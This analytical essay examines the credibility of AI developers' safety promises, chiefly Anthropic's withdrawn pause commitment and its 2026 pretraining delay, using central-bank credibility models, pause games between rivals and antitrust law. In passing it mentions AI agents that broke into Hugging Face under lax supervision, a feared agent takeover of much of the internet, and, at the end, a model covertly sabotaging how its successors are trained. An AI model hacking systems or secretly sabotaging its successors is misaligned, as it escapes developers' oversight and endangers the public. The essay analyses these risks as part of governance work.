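Anthropic's single withdrawal in 9.7 quarters suggests, very roughly, that r, the chance of a promise being rewritten in a given quarter, is 0.10. If b, the quarterly chance of a quiet breach, were 0.05, which is only a guess, then q, the chance of the promise surviving a quarter, would be about 0.86, and its chance of surviving a year would be 53 percent. A law that prevented every quiet breach would raise that to 66 percent, but to raise it further, the law would have to make rewriting harder.

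SB 53 deters developers only slightly from breaking their promises. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, except in good faith and on reasonable grounds, so inventing a justification for changing its framework carries some legal risk. The law also protects employees who work on these risks and report violations to the Attorney General. A developer might therefore hesitate if its staff know the real reason for the change.

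The EU code restricts rewriting frameworks more than California does. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires signatories to keep their frameworks at least state of the art, which should rule out some changes that California allows. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have already reached. A company that has forecast this cannot easily cite it later as an unforeseen reason to change its framework. But signatories still set their own criteria for acceptable risk, and their forecasts may be wide ranges.

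These laws may not cover the promises people care about most. Anthropic notes in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so a commitment that appears only in the policy may not be enforceable under SB 53. Anthropic replaced the policy less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. Even if the law had covered the old pause commitment, Anthropic could have withdrawn that commitment by publishing the new text and its reasons, as it did.

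Anthropic also supported SB 53, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Its support fits its stated wish for rules that apply to its rivals as well, but committed it to little, because the law requires a developer to slow down only if the developer's own framework requires it to.

Legislators can revise their promises too. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment the following March. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, nine months before any could be imposed. Federal law can also override SB 53. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* says that the Trump administration's executive order on state AI laws does not override them by itself but will probably increase the risk of litigation.

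## How employees, critics and investors read developers' promises

A central bank's promise works through the prices that firms set, which statisticians measure and publish. A promise to hold back a dangerous AI model doesn't work through such prices, but it might still influence a researcher choosing an employer, a legislator drafting a law, an investor valuing the company, or an outside scientist estimating how much time is left to solve a safety problem. These people also react to many other things, so it is hard to find cases where the promise itself changed their expectations.

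In the most useful recent case, Anthropic delayed a major training run without having promised to. The delay came in November 2026, nine months after the company withdrew its pause commitment.

### A delay that nothing required

Pretraining is the stage in which a model first learns from a very large body of data. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) reproduces the key passage. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it had at the time, so it delayed the run mainly to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it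 was not satisfied with its progress by January.

The Responsible Scaling Policy probably did not require Anthropic to do this, because its firmest remaining promise to delay applies only when the company has a clear lead. Amodei describes a race in which the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

The essay also disclosed other restrictions, with different terms.

| What Anthropic held back | For how long |
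|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January |
| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers, which detect harmful use, are good enough |
| Full use of one frontier model inside the company | While it continued testing and strengthened its controls |
| Use of each new frontier model in research on making models more capable | The first 14 days after training, as an experiment |

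Some reports confused Anthropic's six-week delay to training with its release pause, which has no six-week limit. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described a six-week delay to a model's release. The headline of Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) also mentions release, although the article correctly describes a six-week delay to training. Eadicicco (2026) reported the release pause for CNN in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A company loses sales immediately when it delays a release, but mostly loses time when it delays a training run.

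Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, quotes a footnote where Amodei says smaller-scale research continues and will make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from building models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens in earlier months.

The 14-day wait is a trial of a rule Amodei wants written into law. Under his proposal, developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve later ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. Anthropic's own wait is roughly a sixth to a quarter as long, so here, as in version 3.0 of its policy, the company asks more of the whole industry than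 it promises to do alone.

### Why a 7 percent rise is weak evidence

Anthropic's shares had begun trading on 19 November. Nolan reported that they rose about 7 percent when the market opened on the day of the essay. The rise does not show that investors trusted the company more for holding back, because they had several other reasons to buy the shares that morning.

The main explanation for the rise in Anthropic's shares was a rumour that the company had found a way to break widely used encryption. *Anthropic-Aktie im Aufwind* (2026), a German market report, linked the rise to a cryptic post by one of the company's security engineers more than three hours before trading opened in New York. *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It’s Discovered Something Earth-Shaking* (Tangermann, 2026) also attributed the day's gains mainly to the encryption rumour. *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方*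 (2026), a Chinese market report from 金融界, instead cited talk of better-than-expected revenue in November.

That evening Anthropic published research on post-quantum encryption, which was more modest than the rumour. Tangermann (2026) reported in *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets* that the shares still held their gains the next morning. Encryption may therefore not fully explain the gains, or some investors may have kept believing the bigger rumour.

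Moves of this size were also ordinary for Anthropic's shares. They fell about 6.6 percent during trading on 23 November (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic Drops 6.6% as AI-Complex Selling Hits Partners*, 2026) and gained 10.98 percent on the last trading day before the essay (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday*, 2026). On the day of the essay they closed up 15.86 percent, while the Nasdaq Composite rose 1.45 percent (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher*, 2026).

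A rough calculation suggests that the delay's own effect on Anthropic's value might be small. 金融界's figures imply that the company was worth about $1.2 trillion before trading opened and had annual revenue of about $81 billion. Even if the delay cost it all of its revenue for six weeks, which it will not, the loss would be about $9 billion, or 0.8 percent of its value. Falling behind a rival could cost more. But if the shares typically move by 7 percent a day, it would take about 190 similar announcements to distinguish an effect of 1 percent from chance.

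The choice of announcement date is also a problem. On 24 November, an Anthropic spokesperson had already mentioned a delay to pretraining in an Axios article about employees' fears. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), a summary of other outlets' reports, suggests that the shares fell that day and closed below their offer price of $83. Anyone who treated that day as the announcement could argue, just as weakly, that investors had punished Anthropic for the delay.

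Even with no other news, a price move would be hard to interpret. Investors might buy because they expect a careful company to have fewer disasters and lawsuits, because they think the delay is mostly for show and will cost little, or because they infer that a model needing so much protection must be very powerful. They might well sell if they believed that Anthropic would sacrifice profits for safety. On the day of the listing, Amodei had said that business pressure would not set the company's pace (EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Reaffirms AI Safety Pledge as Shares Begin Nasdaq Trading* (2026)). Investors who fully believed him had already allowed for delays, so this one should hardly have moved the price.

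### Why people join, and what they fear once inside

Amodei's essay claims that safety practices affect where people work. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people and that many came because of one of its responsible practices. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. If he is right, a safety promise can work a little like a central bank's, because recruits act on it long before anything tests it.

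But Amodei gives no figures, and a practice a company already follows is easier to trust than a promise about the future. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) adds that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite whatever practice they think the company values. Other companies would then overestimate how much that practice matters to recruits.

Anyone who joined Anthropic because of its pause commitment lost that assurance in February 2026. If fewer safety researchers applied afterwards, or more left, that would be good evidence that the promise had mattered. The departures that Nolan describes seem to have had other causes. Several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months, some of them arguing that it has pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters outside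 its headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, and Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns, spoke to them. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. These critics don't trust Anthropic to hold back, but many of them might have protested even if the old promise had still been in force.

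Current employees' doubts are better informed, because employees can see models that outsiders can't. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could safely release their strongest internal models, and some people wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Researchers and employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety. This fear is a forecast of how the companies will behave when restraint is expensive, which can't be inferred from their behavior when restraint cost them little.

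It is unclear how common the fear is. People who talk to a reporter are not a random sample, and nobody asked them the same questions before February. Mills also mostly reports on the two companies together. Comparing them would have been useful, because OpenAI still had a written promise to halt development at its highest risk level, while Anthropic had withdrawn its pause commitment.

Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", whereas in 2023 it had promised that it would. "May" accurately reflects the company's discretion, but it gives a worried employee little to rely on.

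Many employees are now investors as well. Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that staff could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day of trading. An employee who warns that the next model may never be fit to sell risks lowering the value of their remaining shares, which makes the warning somewhat more believable.

In July, employees had appealed to governments in an open letter. More than 1,100 people signed it, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to The AI Daily Brief. According to the letter, the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). The signatories wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They may have doubted their employers' promises, or they may have believed them but thought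 that one company's restraint would achieve little.

Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some training over the summer, and that some people in the industry saw this as a direct result of the letter. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that the break-in at Hugging Face forced his company's pause. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator, hoped that next time companies would act "proactively", before they lost control of anything. Amodei later used the same word for Anthropic's delay.

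### What critics made of the delay

Readers who commented on StanislavKrym's post disagreed about whether the delay was real. One asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another was uneasy that the delay would end around the time the new Congress took office. A third thought faking a pause would sacrifice Anthropic's reputation for little gain, so the company would do it only if it were within a few months of building superintelligence. This is Canetg's last-period problem again, and it would arise just when outsiders most wanted the pause to be real.

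Outsiders cannot settle the first reader's question because they don't know what Anthropic's training schedule would otherwise have been, though evaluators working inside the company might. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, seems to accept that outsiders need evidence. In its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), she writes of the company's progress that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith".

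Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. This roughly describes quasi-commitment. He adds that circumstances sometimes force the company's decisions in ways that are not obvious, which makes its record harder to interpret. If Anthropic behaved well because it had no real choice, outsiders learn little about how it would behave when it had one.

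Opinions about slowing AI development changed during 2026, mostly because of events. *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes people becoming far more alarmed as they learned how poorly OpenAI had supervised the models that broke into Hugging Face. According to The Executive Brief, Stanford professor Andrew Hall thought a global pause would have seemed "totally non-credible" until recently. He attributed the change to several events, including an OpenAI proposal for stronger review of models. He remained sceptical that a pause would work, and other critics suspected that Anthropic was talking about one to promote its listing. All this happened within months of Anthropic's rewrite, so it is very hard to isolate the rewrite's effect on anyone's expectations.

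### How much time the delay buys

Researchers who plan around the arrival of dangerous models need to know how much extra time a developer's restraint will give them. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Using its model, the group estimates that the six-week pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

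Amodei called the same delay "very substantial", but he was comparing it with the gaps between competitors. The forecast is probably so much shorter because research continues in the meantime, so Anthropic can start in January with better methods than it had in November. Neither measure includes the benefit of making the model's weights harder to steal.

The waiting period attracted less attention but could matter more, because it would apply to one model after another.

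| Waiting period, if kept throughout | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty, and the estimates for the longer period generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. They also assume that developers keep to the rule, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment. Suppose that five frontier models arrive during the period, that each wait contributes equally, and that Anthropic is certain to observe the first wait but has an 80 percent chance of continuing after each one. The expected delay in the last column falls from four weeks to about 2.7.

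Lifland's figures are forecasts of what restraint would achieve. To predict whether developers will restrain themselves, forecasters would need a different question, such as whether a named company will go three months without training a frontier model because its safeguards are not ready. If they answered the same question before and after the company revised its promises, the change in their answers would be much better evidence of how the revision affected expectations than the company's share price.

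The waiting period could supply some evidence about whether Anthropic keeps its promises. It applies each time the company trains a model that advances the frontier, and its researchers will presumably want to use that model at once. Evaluators could therefore check repeatedly whether Anthropic keeps the promise when it has a reason not to. If it did so ten times out of ten, that would be good evidence that it will keep to two-week waits, but not that it would pause for a year.

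### What lawmakers took from the companies

Regulators have borrowed from developers' promises. California and New York, for example, required large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) called for slower improvement in what models can do, and Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators. A White House accord then recommended similar steps across the industry, according to Amodei's second essay, though Anthropic's example may not have been the reason.

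In both cases, lawmakers or officials took up something that did not require anyone to stop. While the pause commitment was in force, it had less influence on the law.

Amodei now wants the government to be able to make developers stop. Johnson reports that Amodei is open to limits on the computing power used for AI research, but prefers blocking the training or deployment of models that lack matching safeguards. This would turn the if-then commitment of 2023 into a rule for every company, with the government deciding when it had been met. Lifland prefers limits on computing power and expects bitter arguments over which models to block. He still supports letting the government block models, because he thinks this is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

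The delay could strengthen or weaken the case for legislation. Lawmakers might conclude that a leading company can survive a six-week pause, or that companies already slow down when they need to. Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, said in September that AI regulation would be a top priority for the party's new majority, Johnson reports. A company that expects new rules has good reason to show restraint just before Congress writes them, whether or not it would do so at other times.

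### What discretion achieved

Anthropic gave up at least six weeks of work on its next model and moved well over 100 people to safety and security work, though no written promise required either. It also said openly that its alignment and security were not yet good enough for the next generation of models. This supports Karnofsky's argument that a company can admit such shortcomings more easily when doing so does not commit it to stopping for years.

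But nobody could plan for the delay before Anthropic disclosed it. A recruit choosing between employers in October could have read Amodei's call for a slower pace, which included no dates, and a policy in which Anthropic said only that it would strongly consider pausing. Like the discretionary bank in the cost-shock example, Anthropic responded sensibly but did not benefit from other people's expectations.

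The six-week minimum is now itself a small promise. Like the short, firm commitments that Clymo and Lanteri studied, it lets outsiders plan for the next few weeks but not much further. After that, the length of the delay depends on whether Anthropic is satisfied with its progress, and the passage announcing the delay sets no measurable standard. If pretraining starts in January, Anthropic may have met its standard or may have decided that it could wait no longer. Evaluators inside the company could help outsiders tell which by publishing what they saw. An extension would be more informative, especially if a rival had just released a better model, because Anthropic would be accepting a disadvantage that it had not chosen in advance.

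## Where the monetary comparison fails

In Schaumburg and Tambalotti's model, a central bank benefits a little from a promise with a small chance of surviving, and benefits more as that chance rises. If the plan fails, a sensible successor takes over. This result depends on who makes the promise, who hears it and what happens when it fails, and AI developers differ from the central bank on nearly every point. Some of these differences only make a partial promise less useful, but others can leave it with no effect.

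### Who hears the promise

In the monetary model, the bank's promise influences a very large number of small firms. A firm that half believes the bank holds its price down a little, so expected inflation moves in proportion to the bank's credibility.

A developer's audience is more mixed. Suppose a thousand researchers are considering jobs at a company, and each will accept if the chance that it keeps its safety promises is above some personal minimum. If those minimums are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, raising the company's credibility from 40 to 50 percent brings in another hundred people. The same increase makes no difference to a senator who will base a bill on the company's practices only if that chance is at least 60 percent.

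The comparison therefore holds up fairly well for recruits. It is weaker for legislators, large customers and rival companies, because each makes a few big decisions rather than thousands of small ones. However, a large customer can give a developer a reason to keep its word by threatening to take its business elsewhere, whereas no small firm can punish a central bank. The model leaves out this incentive.

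### Who comes next

When a plan fails in the model, the next policymaker has the same goals as her predecessor and the public, whereas a company's next chief executive may have different goals, and the current one's may change after a bad year.

This matters even while the promise holds. In the one-quarter cost shock, a bank with a 5/6 probability of keeping its promise lowers expected inflation by 0.18 points, assuming a newcomer would keep prices level. If firms instead thought a newcomer would let inflation rise to one point, the one-in-six chance of a newcomer would add 0.17 points to their forecast. That would cancel nearly all the benefit if the bank's plan stayed the same.

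A defender of the comparison could fairly reply that commitment is worth more when successors can't be trusted, because having no promise is also worse. This preserves the conclusion that some credibility is better than none. But a broken promise does more harm here than in the monetary case, where it was fairly harmless because the newcomer simply ended a slump early.

### A burden that grows

The bank's shocks are frequent, small and short-lived. In the cost-shock example, most of the temptation to break the promise passed within a quarter or two, so a bank that resists at first has little trouble keeping the promise afterwards.

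A developer that pauses alone would instead be increasingly tempted to resume as the pause went on. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, reported that the length of tasks AI models can reliably complete was doubling roughly every four months. If that continued, after a year's pause the developer would face rivals whose models could handle tasks eight times as long as at the start. This considerably weakens the monetary conclusion, because the hardest part of the promise comes late. The same was true in Debortoli and colleagues' larger model, which is why low credibility gained so little there.

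Some of a developer's promises resemble the bank's. A promise to publish a Risk Report every few months comes due regularly and imposes a limited burden each time, so the model is a decent guide to the value of making that promise slightly more reliable, though a poor one for a promise to pause for a year or more.

### Who measures, and who bears the cost

Everyone in the monetary model sees the shock and knows whether the plan has survived, so firms are right about q. AI developers mostly measure their own models, so outsiders may go on believing a promise that nobody is keeping. They still respond to it, but they have less reason to think their belief is accurate. If believing the promise leads them to prepare less for an accident, the promise does harm. Evaluators with inside access can partly correct this problem.

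The model's assumption that promises fail at random is a more interesting problem. Critics usually object that a real developer would drop its promise when keeping it hurts most, but in the invented example of booms and slumps, the exit was useful because it was used at such times.

The two cases differ in who is harmed by keeping the promise. The policymaker in that example suffers from the same booms and slumps as everybody else, so when she wants to leave the rule, the public is often better off if she does. A developer loses most from a pause when its model is unusually capable and would sell well, which is probably also when other people most need the pause. Breaking the promise when it is hardest to keep then does harm, and the monetary conclusion can reverse. A promise that is likely to be kept overall may give people almost no protection when they most need it.

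Anthropic would dispute that the burdens differ. Its argument about careless rivals implies that ending a pause early could serve the public too. Whether that is right depends on what the rivals do.

### Two games with a rival

A central bank sets its country's interest rate alone, whereas a developer considering a pause has to guess what its competitors will do. The two games below illustrate this with invented numbers. Two developers each choose whether to pause or race, and the table gives the payoff to one of them.

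| | The other pauses | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 0 |
| Race, first game | 2 | 1 |
| Race, second game | 4 | 1 |

In the first game, a developer would rather pause together with its rival than race ahead of it. Let p be the chance that the rival keeps its promise to pause. Pausing pays 3p on average, and racing pays 2p + (1 − p), which is 1 + p. Pausing is the better choice only if

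3p > 1 + p, so p > 1/2

If the rival's promise to pause has a 45 percent chance of being kept, the developer races, just as it would if the rival had promised nothing. The rival can predict this, so it has no reason to pause either, and the chance that it keeps its promise falls to zero.

In the second game, the payoff from racing against a rival that has paused is 4. The expected payoff from racing is therefore 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p, which is always one more than the expected payoff from pausing. Even a developer certain that its rival will pause does better by racing, so more credible promises from the rival can't give it a reason to pause. The developer's own payoffs have to change, for instance through a fine of more than 1 for racing.

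To compare this with the monetary model, suppose both developers try to pause whenever trying is worthwhile, and each attempt fails at random with probability 1 − q, as in quasi-commitment. In the first game, when q is above one half, each developer's average payoff is 1 + 2q², so each gets a share q² of the possible gain. The monetary figures come from Schaumburg and Tambalotti's formulas with the small weight on output.

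| Keeping probability (q) | Share of gain, central bank | Share of gain, first game | Share of gain, second game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% | 31% | 0% | 0% |
| 60% | 51% | 36% | 0% |
| 80% | 75% | 64% | 0% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The central bank gains from every increase in credibility, but developers in the first game get nothing until q passes one half, and then get about a quarter of the gain at once. Even above one half they may fail, because a developer that expects its rival not to try should race, however reliable both could have been. Himmels and Kirsanova's model has similar expectation traps.

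The more rivals a developer has, the more reliable each one must be. If a single rival can spoil the pause by racing, a developer in the first game needs better than even odds that all its rivals will keep to the pause. With three rivals acting independently, each must be about 79 percent likely to do so, and with seven, about 91 percent.

The comparison with a central bank still holds in some cases. A developer with a long lead can ignore its rivals for a while, and a government that sets rules for every company in its country is a single policymaker. The games also treat a pause as one large decision, but a developer may lose so little from a short one that it is worth making whatever the others do. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, and Anthropic also stopped some of its own (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*), both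 without waiting for a joint agreement.

### Which game the developers think they are in

Axios called the race "the classic prisoner's dilemma", the usual name for the second game. But its description fits both games: everyone may be safer slowing down together, and anyone who slows down alone risks defeat. Telling the games apart requires knowing what a developer would do if it were certain its rivals had stopped.

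Anthropic answered that question in June, saying it expected that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Those are the preferences of the first game. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, seems to share them. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he called it "absurd" for anyone who understands the stakes to race forward regardless of the consequences.

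In the same document, however, Anthropic wrote that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", since a developer that secretly kept going could get ahead of all the others. That sounds like the second game. Perhaps Anthropic trusts itself more than it trusts others, or perhaps companies would honour a pause when watched and be tempted to break it only in secret. Outsiders have little evidence either way, because no company has yet had to choose whether to pause while its rivals were verifiably stopped.

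Verification can make the second game more like the first. Suppose a developer that races during a joint pause is caught with probability d, and the other then resumes at once, leaving both with 1. Cheating then yields 4 − 3d on average, which is less than 3 if d is above one third, so an inspector who catches two cheats in five would be enough. A larger incentive to cheat requires better inspection. If inheriting the lead were worth 10 instead of 4, the inspector would have to catch at least 78 percent of cheats, and more if cheats kept part of their head start.

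Anthropic thinks a verifiable pause in AI development will be hard to achieve. It points out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and use general-purpose equipment. Countries have built verification systems for weapons, such as the one for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but doing so took decades. A meaningful pause would also require several well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with agreement on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

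The June statement doesn't commit Anthropic to much by itself. Two developers can each promise to pause if the other does, keep that promise and go on racing, because neither condition is ever met. Such conditional promises remove the risk of being left behind, the main fear in the first game, but somebody still has to arrange for everyone to stop at the same time.

### What the employees asked for in July

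*Pacing the Frontier*, the open letter of July 2026, asked for help with that arrangement but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that the signatories he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause, with third-party support when the time came, rather than a pause itself. OpenAI and Anthropic have both endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

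If developers are in the first game, a letter like this is useful even though it binds nobody, because each company learns that people at the others would prefer a joint slowdown. It is better evidence about staff than about the executives who would have to order a pause, although some executives signed too. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list made on 28 July, in which 267 of the 1,134 signatures are anonymous. A rival can't learn much from the anonymous ones. In the second game, the letter would make no difference until governments had built the tools its signatories ask for.

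In an earlier appeal, in 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no developer stopped. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, attributes this to the problem in the first game, that no company could be confident the others would follow. Amodei instead thinks the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about aligning dangerous ones, so there was little to do with the extra time. If he is right, even a joint pause would have achieved little in 2023, and more credible promises would not have changed that. He now believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

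Amodei is also asking for less than a pause. His proposal, which he calls pacing, lets training continue but gives companies time to align and safeguard their models, and evaluators time to confirm that they have done so. A company that does this alone loses less than one that stops, so it needs less confidence that its rivals will do the same.

In September he took an even easier first step, promising that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. He described these evaluators as the key to verifying any later promises about pace. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes Sam Altman as replying that this was "a great idea, and we will do the same". It is encouraging that a rival matched a safety promise within days, but admitting evaluators is a far smaller sacrifice for a company than pausing. Building up from small steps makes sense in the first game, but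 in the second it helps only if the evaluators become good enough at catching cheats.

None of this yet includes China. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, observes that Anthropic's June statement never uses the word "China", and argues that a global pause can't happen without Beijing. He also thinks nobody could enforce one without monitoring the supply of advanced chips. Amodei welcomes a hotline that the White House has since arranged with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline may help the two governments trust each other a little more, but it doesn't let either verify whether the other has stopped training.

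### A promise that may be illegal to strengthen

A government that wants its central bank to keep its word can write the goal into law, but antitrust law discourages American developers from binding one another. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, and Felstead explains that courts treat agreements between competitors to limit output as illegal in themselves, whatever the reasons. A joint pause is, at least in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

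Felstead applies this to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer pauses. Other developers learn of it and stop work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the model meets set safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies bind themselves to the scheme.

| Form of the pause | Legal risk, in Felstead's view |
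|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers pauses | Easier to defend, but one company's failed test still holds back another's products |
| The companies sign a formal agreement with one another | High, because a court may treat it as a plain limit on output |

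The features that would make a pause hold, such as notification, inspection and penalties for cheating, are also good evidence of an illegal agreement. In terms of the first game, companies face the least legal risk when their promises probably fall below the threshold, and the risk rises as the promises become firm enough to work.

Companies may not be able to defend a pause on safety grounds. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as contrary to the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward a pause triggered by tests and monitored by outsiders, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who aren't the companies' customers. But a company's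 lawyers would still have to weigh years of litigation, triple damages and suits by state attorneys general.

The threat became concrete in September 2026, when four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a proposed class action (Slashdot, *Lawsuit Says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI And Google Made Illegal Agreement*, 2026). They allege that the four companies behind these products agreed to slow AI development, which may have harmed paying customers (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The plaintiffs will presumably have to show that the companies made an agreement, not just that several executives said similar things in public. Altman had answered another executive's promise that month, and even a weak case could make the executives more careful about doing so.

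Amodei has said that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Hanley and Rao (2026), however, in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's appeal for an exemption from antitrust law "a ruse". Their suspicion is reasonable, since companies legally allowed to agree to slow down together could also use their meetings to protect prices or keep out newcomers. Felstead, who wants to make safety agreements possible, also opposes a general exemption.

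He prefers a statute that orders developers to stop at set thresholds, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. The statute would also solve the second game if the penalty were large enough and inspectors could detect violations. He thought in June that Congress was unlikely to pass one soon. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could instead issue new guidance on how they would judge a safety pause. That would be a smaller improvement, and state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue.

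### When one failure may be final

In the monetary model, losses add up over many quarters. A broken promise causes some inflation or lost output, and then a new plan begins, so it makes sense to judge a central bank by its average loss. The average is much less informative if a single broken promise can cause irreversible harm.

Suppose a developer has to keep the same promise repeatedly, and each time it breaks the promise there is a 5 percent chance of a final catastrophe. Both the 5 percent figure and the number of occasions are invented.

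| Chance of keeping the promise each time | Chance of no catastrophe in 10 occasions | Chance of no catastrophe in 50 occasions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 8% |
| 50% | 78% | 28% |
| 90% | 95% | 78% |
| 99% | More than 99% | 98% |

Partial reliability still does a lot of good when harm is irreversible, so some is still better than none, but irreversibility undermines the idea that a modest amount is enough. Keeping the promise half the time cuts the chance of disaster by about 44 percent over ten occasions, but by only 22 percent over fifty, because a developer that often breaks its word will probably cause a disaster eventually. A 90 percent record would be excellent for a central bank, but in this example it leaves more than a one in five chance of disaster over fifty occasions.

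Two of the remedies described earlier also stop working. Sunakawa and Nakata's central bank keeps its promises because it will need people to believe it in the next crisis, but after a final catastrophe there may be no next crisis in which a developer needs to be believed. Past failures of this kind can't be used to estimate the danger either, because the first would also be the last, and until it happened every developer's record would show none.

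Most broken promises would not cause irreversible harm. Amodei describes the economic damage from the break-in at Hugging Face as minimal, and the episode persuaded him and others to be more careful. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of AI agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The world could probably recover from that too, at great expense. For harms of this size, it is still useful to weigh average losses, as monetary economists do.

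Delay can also cause serious, irreversible losses. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and a long pause in AI development might postpone cures for others. If a pause let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, which Amodei argues must not happen, the result could be hard to undo. But a developer that pauses unnecessarily can usually start again, having lost time and perhaps its lead, whereas nobody can recall a dangerous model's weights once thieves have copied them. This difference favours caution, though less strongly if a careless rival would use the time to build the same model.

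Irreversible harm may also be hard to detect at the time. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic asks developers to show that their AI systems will not carry out sabotage that "irreversibly and substantially" raises the odds of a later catastrophe. It adds that irreversible sabotage would generally go unnoticed, for instance because a model has secretly changed how its successors are trained. A developer could let this happen by skipping a safeguard it had promised, and for some time afterwards people would still believe it had kept the promise.
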